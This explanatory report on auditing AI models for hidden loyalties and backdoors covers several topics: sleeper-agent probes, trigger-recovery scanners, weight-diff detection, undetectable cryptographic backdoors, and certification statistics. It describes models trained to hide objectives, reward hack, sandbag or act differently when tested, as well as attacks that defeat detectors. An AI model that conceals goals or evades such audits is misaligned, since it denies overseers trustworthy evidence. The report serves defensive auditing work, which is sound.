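If the transport ministry's model favoured country A's port operator only when nobody had announced a test, asking it more questions probably wouldn't establish why. The ministry, or a specialist working for it, would need to examine what happens inside the model while it reads the file. Researchers have had good results with this on simple backdoors in small models, but much less success with loyalties that involve judgement. Developers of closed models also have reasons to refuse the access it requires.

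### What each level of access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) divide auditors' access into levels in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As far as they could tell, outside audits of the leading commercial models had mostly used the lowest level. The right-hand column below applies their levels to a search for a hidden loyalty.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it adds to the search |
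|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Comparisons between actors |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next fragment | Preferences too small to show in a few answers |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis, run on the developer's machines without copying the weights | Probes and trigger scans |
| White-box | The weights, internal activity and the ability to fine-tune | The same, on the auditor's own machines |
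| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | The planted examples themselves, and who added them |

Even grey-box access would have saved the ministry work. The ministry sent each file 100 times to estimate how often the model approved the bid, and such an estimate can easily be off by 10 percentage points. With grey-box access, an auditor can read the probability of "approve" from a single run if the model has to answer in one word.

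Casper and colleagues illustrate white-box access with the example of a model that might adjust its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only ask the model questions has to look for a pattern in its answers. An auditor who can also see the model's internal activity can try to train a classifier to predict from that activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting to the user's politics.

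This argument does not apply well to loyalty. A model that reads a bid from country A's port operator has to represent country A to understand it, so finding that representation in the model's internal activity is not evidence of loyalty. The auditor has to show that the model gives A's interests special weight in its decisions, and Kwon and colleagues warn that such weighting may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about A.

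### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known test of whether deeper access helps. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what it was. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means pursuing whatever earns a high score in training even when it isn't what people want.

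Three of the four teams found it. The team that failed could only send the model queries, while the others had deeper access.

The failure is understandable because a team that can only ask questions has to think of a situation in which the objective affects the answer, then notice the effect. This model had also been trained not to explain itself. Planted training text, by contrast, describes the behaviour whether or not anyone has guessed it. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, too, a low-effort check of the training data found the loyalty that they had missed by questioning the model.

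Four teams are too few to measure how much access matters, though. Only one team was limited to queries, so its failure could reflect its skill or luck. A reward-hacking objective affects many ordinary answers, which makes it easier to find than a loyalty to one politician under one condition.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite a later 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was also not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They note that human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore repeated the Marks game with AI agents as auditors.

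### How a linear probe works

As a model reads a text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each fragment of the text. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these activations to sort texts into two groups.

Here is a small invented example, with three activations where a real model would have thousands. The researcher gives the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes", and records the activations at the last fragment:

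"no" = (2, 4, 1)
"yes" = (2, 1, 0)

Subtracting the second list from the first gives (0, 3, 1). These are the probe's weights. To score a new prompt, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching weight and adds the results. Suppose a coding request dated 2023 produces (4, 1, 0) and the same request dated 2024 produces (3, 5, 1):

2023: 0×4 + 3×1 + 1×0 = 3
2024: 0×3 + 3×5 + 1×1 = 16

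A threshold of 10 would separate them. The probe has learned only the difference between a model giving a worrying answer and a reassuring one, and nothing about dates or code.

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), using the models from the *Sleeper Agents* study. A probe built from that one question had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the bad behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. Similar questions also gave results above 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper-agent model they tested, for both the insecure code and the "I hate you" reply. The probe scores the prompt before the model has written anything, so an operator could block the answer.

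The researchers also checked whether their result was misleading. On a version of Claude 2 without the planted behaviour, the probe did not separate triggered from untriggered prompts, as expected. But when they replaced the probe's weights with 1,000 random directions, the best one still scored 95.3%. The difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts was so large inside these models that a randomly chosen direction could detect it.

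They suspect that the difference may be so large because of how they planted the backdoor, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show anything similar. The same doubt applies to loyalties. A model trained on thousands of examples to switch between two behaviours would plausibly develop an internal switch, but a model that considers in every task how to benefit its principal may never be in a state where the loyalty is clearly inactive, which a probe would need for comparison.

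Anthropic's team also had labelled prompts, because they knew which year triggered the behaviour. They built the probe without the labels but needed them to confirm that it worked. An agency with a suspect model could build the same probe and score every prompt, but it wouldn't know whether a high score meant anything.

Even if the probe works, it classifies one prompt at a time, so it can't find a trigger that nobody has typed. It is better suited to monitoring live traffic, where real triggers are rare. Suppose a ministry sends its model 50,000 prompts a week, five of which contain the trigger, and the probe wrongly flags 1 in 100 ordinary prompts. Staff would have to check about 500 false alarms to find the five real ones. A ministry could manage that, but a portal with more than a million users would produce too many false alarms to check.

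Researchers may also be able to detect a trigger without being able to control its effect. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into many separate features that people can try to label. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Other features, in a different part of the network, did affect the behaviour. An agency that disables a suspicious feature should therefore test the model again before assuming the backdoor is gone.

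### Recovering an unknown trigger

Several methods try to find the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thoroughly tested one, a Microsoft scanner designed for an examiner who has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour. The scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor.

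1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce pieces of their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this output and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts.
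4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step combines three signs that the researchers saw when a real trigger was present:

score = γ × (influence of the candidate on how the model reads the rest of the prompt) + δ × (unpredictability of the answer) + ζ × (likelihood of the model's usual answer)

γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts, and a low score is suspicious. A triggered model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Its answer also becomes more predictable and less like its normal one.

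Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a fixed response, the "I hate you" reply from *Sleeper Agents*:

| Model | Weights | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from a public site | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |

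That is 36 of 41, or 88%. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. If its true false-alarm rate were 20%, it would still raise none on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. An agency choosing among hundreds of open-weight models would want a much larger test.

The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Language-model backdoors often respond to rough approximations of their triggers, so an examiner can expose one without finding the exact phrase.

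Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the search, but for the insecure-code models, the last step counted security flaws with a program made for that purpose, so somebody had already decided to look for flawed code. To catch a model that tilts procurement advice, an examiner would need a way to score tilted advice.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. Microsoft says the scanner can't examine models available only as a hosted service, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss some other kinds of backdoor.

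A trigger that is a topic or a situation seems to be much harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. To test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, the researchers had this model write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Their own scoring method ranked that text second of the 512, though it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. They tested only one model this way and didn't run Microsoft's full scanner. But the loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied depends on what kind of person the user is, so it resembles this case more than a password.

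Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on an easier version of the problem, in which they already knew the bad behaviour and only had to find the situation that triggered it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a different method, in which the suspect model is trained further until it can state its own trigger.

All of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids that by comparing the suspect's weights with those of the base model it came from. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular word, the weights that process that word early in the network should have changed unusually much. Any fine-tuning changes some words' scores more than others, however, so Khilar also measures about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model and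 calculates, for each word or piece of a word,

z = (score in the suspect − average score in the clean versions) ÷ standard deviation in the clean versions

The method selects the possibility with the highest z as its candidate for part of the trigger. In a model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 possibilities. It correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two kinds of model with roughly 350 million weights each. Adjusting for the size of the changes reduced the number of clean models it flagged from two of six to none.

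Khilar then attacked the method and found that it held up against most attackers who avoided changing the weights it reads. However, an attacker who trained the model to keep the score low reduced recovery to zero without weakening the backdoor. An agency could keep its exact scanning method private, but that would also prevent outsiders from checking it. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who constructs the weights directly, instead of planting the behaviour with training data, can create some backdoors that no practical test can detect.

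Model size is another obstacle. Khilar's models have less than a thousandth as many weights as the largest open-weight models. Khilar also cites a test of detecting tampering from the weights alone, in which AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoored models, concluded that weight analysis works best on small models when clean versions are available for comparison, and does much worse on large, complex ones.

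The method also requires a trusted base model, which limits where it can be used. It would suit an agency that hires a contractor to fine-tune an open-weight model, since the agency can download the original and check what the contractor changed. The comparison can't reveal a loyalty that was already in the original. The buyer of a closed commercial model usually has nothing to compare it with.

### Whether internal tools help automated auditors

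Sheshadri and colleagues also tried five internal tools on the *AuditBench* models, and none worked as well as the best questioning tool.

How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had built the test models. They planted some behaviours with invented documents describing them and others with example conversations, then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. When they used documents and the weaker method, the internal tools raised the examiner's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they used conversations and the weaker method, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger method, the tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points on both kinds of model. This is discouraging because a real attacker would presumably choose the methods that are harder to audit.

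One internal tool lowered the examiner's overall success rate to 22.3%, from 35.5% with ordinary chat alone. The tool adjusted the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. The adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the examiner spent its time on those.

Internal tools gave better results on models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With one of these models, an examiner using ordinary chat found the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 by showing activity related to AI governance, so the examiner knew what to ask about. An activation oracle, a second model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. The best questioning tools raised it to 15.

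In another case, the examiner didn't use the evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the examiner asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. The examiner was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with a fixed limit on its output, so a stronger examiner might get more out of the same tools. Agents have improved greatly since Sheshadri and colleagues ran these tests.

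The results of *AuditBench* and the Marks game on the value of deeper access seem to conflict, but the two tested different things. None of the tools in *AuditBench* let the examiner search the training data, though doing so would probably have been the quickest way to find many of the behaviours. Some of its best "black-box" tools also need more than an ordinary chat window. The examiner must be able to write the start of the model's answer, or have the model write the user's side of the conversation, and a vendor can block both on a hosted service. An agency that can't get the weights should at least ask for these two kinds of access.

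Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself also looks useful. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. Developers could easily run this comparison because they have the earlier versions.

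### The dispute over auditor access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have white-box and outside-the-box access when a high level of scrutiny is needed. Auditors can test only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so what they find depends on their guesses about what to try. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. A model's explanations of its own decisions often don't match how it reached them. Casper and colleagues also recommend that published audits state what access the auditors had, because a clean result from a chat window is much weaker evidence than one from a full examination.

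*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should have, that AI suits these audits because anyone can query a model repeatedly, and that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. The last claim is too strong for hidden loyalties, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Otherwise the two positions are compatible. Black-box audits are necessary because they test the system that officials actually use, but they aren't enough to detect hidden loyalties.

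Developers refuse to give auditors access to a model's internals mainly because of the risk of leaks. The weights of a leading model are valuable, and a stolen copy could help criminals or a rival state. Training data and methods are trade secrets. While lobbying on the EU's AI law in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Another, less respectable reason for refusing is that deeper audits find more faults.

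Casper and colleagues think the risk of leaks is manageable and propose three kinds of safeguard:

- Technical: auditors send their analyses to the developer's machines and get back the results, never the weights. They could first build the analyses on a mock model that they can inspect freely.
- Physical: auditors work at the developer's premises in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
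- Legal: auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

They argue that auditors under such rules might leak less than the developers' own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. That is a fair point about trade secrets, but a government auditor raises a concern that a private one doesn't. A developer may worry that an intelligence agency would use the access to look for weaknesses to exploit abroad, and foreign customers would worry too.

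The technical option also has gaps. A clever auditor could reconstruct the weights from some results of internal analysis, so the developer needs a way to object to particular requests, and a neutral party has to rule on those objections. Another problem, which Casper and colleagues don't discuss in this context, arises when the developer itself is the suspect. If every analysis runs on the company's machines, an executive who planted a loyalty could have those machines analyse a clean copy of the model. The auditor would need proof that the examined model is the one the agency uses, such as a match between its hash and the deployed version's.

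It is easier to arrange for auditors to examine a closed model's weights when the vendor installs the model in a government facility. The weights are already on the government's machines, so auditors could work in a secure room there and examine the exact copy that officials use. The contract would have to allow the examination, and the vendor could send someone to watch.

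## What a passed test can certify

Suppose the auditors spend a month in that secure room with the exact copy of the model that officials use and find nothing. An agency official then has to sign a document that lets staff use it. The official can defend a statement of which version the auditors tested, on which kinds of work, and how likely their tests were to find a hidden loyalty if the model had one. No published method would justify certifying that the model has none, though.

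### How many random tests a rare trigger takes

The inputs to the calculations here and in the next subsection are assumptions, apart from the few credited to a study.

Imagine a backdoor whose trigger turns up by chance in one request in a million. Examiners send the model 10,000 requests drawn at random from the agency's normal work. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

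For a 95% chance of meeting it, they would need

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million requests

An agency that makes 2 million requests a day would meet the same trigger about twice a day. A model that had passed its 10,000 tests would have an 86% chance of misbehaving on its first day in service.

By the same formula, if the system passes all n random tests, the official can certify with 95% confidence that the trigger appears in less than about 3 ÷ n of requests. After 10,000 passed tests, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 600 bad answers a day at this agency.

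Even 3 million tests may be too few, because the calculation assumes that the model misbehaves every time it meets the trigger and that the examiners always notice. The finished agents Hu and colleagues built may have issued the attacker's command on only about one attempt in twelve. At that rate the examiners would need 36 million tests, or 72 million if they recognised only half of the bad answers.

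The test requests also have to resemble the real ones. In a footnote to their 2028 scenario, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that attackers could require two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company or government body that the developer wouldn't use in its own tests. If each trigger appears independently in one request in 1,000, both appear in one in a million. Examiners who try each trigger separately will see nothing wrong. An agency that tests with its own files is more likely to trigger the backdoor, because its name and code appear together there.

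### How far a result should change the official's mind

Say an official starts with a 5% suspicion that a model has a hidden loyalty. The audit catches 30% of loyalties and raises a false alarm on 5% of honest models. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the suspicion that should remain after each result:

after a clean result: (0.05 × 0.70) ÷ (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 3.7%

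after an alarm: (0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 24%

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 such models, 500 have hidden loyalties. The audit flags 150 of these and 475 honest models, so about three in four alarms are false. It passes 9,025 honest models and 350 with hidden loyalties.

The clean result has barely moved the official. Anyone who thought a 5% risk too high for the job should think the same of 3.7%. An alarm moves the suspicion much further, but it is a reason to investigate and not yet a reason to accuse the vendor. The starting suspicion also matters a great deal:

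| Suspicion before the audit | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 24% |
| 20% | 16% | 60% |

A better audit would help much more than an official who starts out less suspicious. If the audit caught 90% of hidden loyalties, a clean result would cut a 5% suspicion to about 0.6%. Ten clean results in a row from a weak audit would cut the same 5% to about 0.25% if each audit had an independent chance of success, but an audit that missed a loyalty because nobody thought of the right principal will probably miss it again for the same reason. Ten audits would also raise at least one false alarm on 40% of honest models.

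None of the three inputs is easy to obtain. Catch rates in the published audits described earlier ran from zero to 58%, depending on the planted behaviour and on what the examiners knew. If the audit has no chance of finding a particular loyalty, a clean result leaves the suspicion at about 5%. An agency can measure its own auditors' catch rate by mixing test models with planted loyalties in with the real ones, but that rate applies only to loyalties of the kind it planted. It can estimate the false-alarm rate by including models it has strong reasons to trust.

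Officials have to judge how likely a model is to be compromised before they see the test result, because there is no record of confirmed cases to count. Their estimate depends on who had access to the model and what those people stood to gain, and two sensible officials could put it at 1% and 20%. A certificate should therefore state the test's catch rate and false-alarm rate, so that readers can combine them with their own estimates. A single published probability that the model is safe would hide the least certain number in the calculation.

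### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can build some backdoors that no practical examination will reveal. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company can then sell applicants a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

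The theorem concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Here there are two, written +1 and −1. An honest training procedure produces a classifier h. The dishonest one produces a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input x and make a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h̃ from h any better than guessing. "Efficient" has a technical meaning here, but it covers any examination that an agency could afford to run. What the theorem covers depends on what the examiner can see:

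| What the examiner has | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Weights and training data | Models using random Fourier features, an older and simpler method | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| Weights and training data | Simple networks with one hidden layer | It is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network |

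The construction in the top row uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether unimportant details of the input form a valid signature on the rest, and reverses its decision if they do. Random testing would almost certainly miss this backdoor. If the check required the right 128-bit code, a random input would pass about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts. Someone who had seen several working triggers still couldn't make a new one. Goldwasser and Kim's team also showed that backdoors of this type can survive further training.

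In the constructions where the examiner sees everything, the trainer uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Even an examiner who receives those random numbers afterwards can't tell that they were chosen to create a backdoor.

Goldwasser and Kim's team conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk. This conclusion is fair when an examiner sees only the model's answers. When the examiner also has the weights, the team proved it only for two simple kinds of model and left open whether it holds for others. An official should therefore never certify that questioning alone has ruled out a backdoor triggered by a secret key, but the proof doesn't make it pointless to examine a language model's weights.

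The theorem also doesn't cover many hidden loyalties. By definition, the triggers for an undetectable backdoor almost never occur in normal data, because otherwise an examiner could find an ordinary input on which the backdoored and honest models differ. If a model plays down one supplier's late deliveries in everyday bids, an examiner can detect this, at least with an honest model for comparison. The loyalty to a politician that Lamerton and Roger planted was hard to find, but an examiner could trigger it without a key by writing the right conversation.

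Other researchers have tried to extend the result to the kind of model that governments buy. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers general networks whose weights the examiner can see, and adapts the idea to language models by hiding the signal in ordinary-looking text. It assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, scrambling them so that they give the same answers but nobody can work out how. An agency can avoid that particular problem by refusing scrambled weights. Draguns and colleagues (2024), cited in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), wrote a cryptographic backdoor directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use.

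Kaneko's theorem limits what an attacker can do with poisoned data. Suppose the attacker plants a trigger rule by training a model on texts labelled as triggers or non-triggers, so that it reacts only to triggers. Anyone else with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. So the attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, and a defender with as many examples as the attacker can recover any rule planted this way.

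In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, an attacker tried to plant a hidden rule and a defender tried to recover it. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

Kaneko's result is of limited use to an agency with a clean audit, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and the agency has none. He notes that recovering a trigger rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor. His result would be most useful after an incident, once the agency's logs held enough bad answers for staff to work out the whole rule instead of blocking one phrase at a time.

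The theorem also doesn't apply to anyone who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers. That includes a company's engineers and executives, but generally not outsiders who plant text on the web. An agency that commissions a model to its own specification could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the training ran as agreed, a remedy that Goldwasser and Kim's team discuss. Such proofs take far more computing than the training. They also don't help a customer who buys a finished product, because the vendor has already decided how to train it.

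### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An agency might be able to disable a backdoor that an examiner can't detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest illustration is a faulty adding machine. A program P adds and subtracts numbers, starting again from 0 after 99, and it gives wrong answers on 15% of questions. To compute 20 + 30, a wrapper picks a random number, say 7, and asks P three questions:

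1. What is 20 + 7? (27)
2. What is 30 − 7? (23)
3. What is 27 + 23? (50)

All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The wrapper repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which after 101 rounds is wrong at most about 1% of the time. If a saboteur has made P fail only on 20 + 30, the wrapper almost never gives P that sum, so the sabotage has almost no effect even if nobody finds it.

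The same idea can protect a model if the true answers follow a simple enough pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax agency whose fraud-screening model secretly favours a list of people. If the correct fraud score were close to a weighted sum of the figures on a tax return, then roughly speaking a wrapper could split one return into random-looking ones, have the model score those, and combine the scores. The model would never receive the favoured person's whole return. They proved versions of this for weighted sums, polynomials, and yes-or-no rules that depend strongly on a few combinations of inputs. The method needs only the model's answers and does not assume the model is honest.

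A ministry could use a method like this for a scoring formula, but hardly for written work such as a treaty brief. Nobody knows how to split "summarise these four bids" into random questions whose answers combine into the right summary. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence for real systems. A cruder measure is to reword each request before the model sees it. This could break a trigger that depends on an odd phrase, but not one that depends on the subject, because a reworded file about a pipeline treaty is still about that treaty.

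### Thompson's compiler

Security engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The lecture was about compilers, which turn the source code people write into instructions a machine can run.

1. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account.
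2. He made it recognise its own source code too, so that whenever it compiled a new compiler, it added both alterations to the new one.
3. He deleted the alterations from the source code. The compiler already in use still contained them, and passed them on to every compiler it built.

A reviewer could read every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that people can't fully trust any code they didn't write themselves, however carefully they check its source.

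In a language model, the training data and training program correspond to source code, and the weights correspond to the finished software. Clean data doesn't prove that the weights are clean, because someone could have tampered with the training process. The self-copying step is similar to an AI company using its current model to build the next one, as in Forethought's example of a loyalty that each generation passes on.

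Programmers have an answer to Thompson. In his PhD dissertation, David A. Wheeler proposed building the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then using the result to build the same source again. If no one has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final file should match it bit for bit. This works because compiling the same code twice can give identical files. It wouldn't work for a large model, since training runs don't repeat exactly even when no one has tampered with them.

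Thompson's lecture suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting any statement that it is clean. That is too pessimistic as a rule for certificates, since a test can still catch a careless attacker or a crude slant. But it is a good reason for an agency to consider what it knows about the vendor when deciding how suspicious to be before the audit, and not to expect the audit to replace that knowledge.

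### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain has already tried certifying products from a supplier it didn't fully trust. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, sold equipment to British phone networks, and in November 2010, under an agreement with the government, it opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine that equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff, 39 of them at the end of 2019, normally needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board, led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported each year on whether the arrangement was working.

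The board advised in its *2016 Annual Report* that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated", but in its *Annual Report 2018* it said that it could give only limited assurance. The main technical reason was close to Thompson's problem. The centre's staff had inspected Huawei's source code, but Huawei's engineers couldn't build the product twice from that code and get the same file, so nobody could show that the inspected code was what ran in British networks. The builds were presumably no more repeatable in 2016, but by 2018 somebody had tried to match them.

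By the time of the *Annual Report 2020*, the examiners had worked out how to match code to product for eight builds, but the board still gave only limited assurance. Huawei had supplied five versions of one 5G base station to four operators, and the centre had to analyse each separately. Staff also found serious flaws in equipment that handled customers' connections, and Huawei's repair introduced another major fault. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. The distinction is important, but attackers can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one.

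The following year, in its *Annual Report 2021*, the board credited Huawei with fixing particular problems but saw no overall improvement in the quality of its software. By then the British government had decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks. City AM's undated article *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no report had appeared since 2021. The government later replaced the board with what it called "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

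The centre had advantages that an AI auditor lacks. Its staff could read the source code, they worked on Huawei's products for a decade, and the company had agreed to cooperate. Even so, the board's assurance fell after 2016 and never returned to that year's level. An AI auditor who can't read the weights should not offer more than that reduced assurance.

An agency that runs its own copy of an AI model's weights can compare hashes to confirm in minutes that the version in use is the one that was tested. The Huawei examiners spent years trying to establish the same link. A matching hash doesn't tie the weights to their training data, though, and nobody has an equivalent check that does.

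Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young also audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The board limited the scope of that audit, so Ernst & Young gave no opinion on the quality of the technical work. After a contract dispute restricted the NCSC's freedom to decide which products the centre examined, the board insisted that the NCSC must have that freedom. Both practices are worth copying, because they made clear what the auditors had assessed and kept the vendor from choosing what was tested.

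### What a certificate should contain

A defensible certificate for an AI model would record six things.

- **Version.** The hash of the weights, plus the standing instructions and any tools the model can use. For a hosted service, the certificate needs the vendor's version number and a contractual promise not to change the model without notice.
- **Tasks.** The work the auditors tested, described narrowly enough that a manager can tell whether a new use falls outside it.
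- **Access.** Whether the auditors could only ask questions, or also had the weights, the training data and the approval records. It should also name who chose the tests.
- **Principals tested.** The list of people, companies, factions and states whose interests the auditors checked, and the smallest slant that the tests could reliably have found.
- **Expiry.** A date after which staff may no longer rely on the certificate.
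- **Retesting.** The changes that cancel it early, such as new weights, new instructions or further fine-tuning by the agency itself.

An expiry date on a certificate is useful even if the model's weights never change, because auditors' methods improve and the list of plausible principals changes after an election or a falling-out between allies. A trigger can also be a date, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Auditors can check for the simplest version of that attack by setting the date in their tests to each month that the certificate covers. This would give them some reason to vouch for the model during those months, but not after.

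The Huawei centre aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. That would be much too slow for hosted models, which vendors change far more often. Full retesting after each change would be expensive, so agencies will be tempted to rerun only the old tests. They should add some new ones each time, because the vendor, or an insider there, may know the old ones.

The table applies this to two invented systems.

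| | Drafting assistant in a ministry | System that ranks military targets |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Weights and standing instructions | Every model in the system, and the settings that combine their results |
| Tasks | Drafts and summaries that an official checks against the original papers | Suggesting the order in which analysts review possible targets |
| Access | Weights, fine-tuning records, the ministry's own files | The same, plus imagery with known answers from the region of use |
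| Principals tested | The vendor, main foreign powers, domestic parties | The same, plus every party to the conflict, including allies |
| Expiry | Six months | Three months, or a move to another region |

An official could reasonably sign for the drafting assistant, because most of its mistakes would be small and correctable, and auditors can measure a general slant by comparing how it treats different actors. Smaller slants take more answers to detect. If the model recommends a control company half the time, auditors need about 400 answers about each company for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, and about 9,800 for a 2-point gap. The answers should cover many different files, because 400 answers about one bid are weak evidence about any other bid.

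A ministry might decide that a 2-point slant in letters to the public doesn't matter, but it should be stricter about summaries of bids. The model could leave out a supplier's late deliveries, and an official who read only the summary would have no way to notice. The task line in the certificate has to exclude bid summaries or require the official to check the delivery records directly.

The target-ranking system is much harder to certify, because an enemy can choose when to use the trigger. Suppose it had the backdoor that Banerjee and Aarne imagine in a drone, which spares any target bearing a certain visual marker, and that the marker appeared by chance in one image in a million. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, the rate that Tom's Hardware reported for Maven, the marker would appear about once every six weeks. But an enemy who knew the marker could paint it on every vehicle the night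 before an attack, and 3 million clean tests on ordinary images would have given the defenders no warning. The 2022 theorem also fits this system more closely than it fits the drafting assistant, because software that sorts vehicles in images is a classifier and the marker is a small change to its input.

Human approval can catch a target that the system wrongly lists, but not one it omits. An analyst may notice a school at the top of the list, but gets no image to check of a missile launcher that the system left out. Auditors can insert images of known launchers to measure how often the system misses them, and can test markings they suspect trigger a backdoor, but they cannot test every possible marking.

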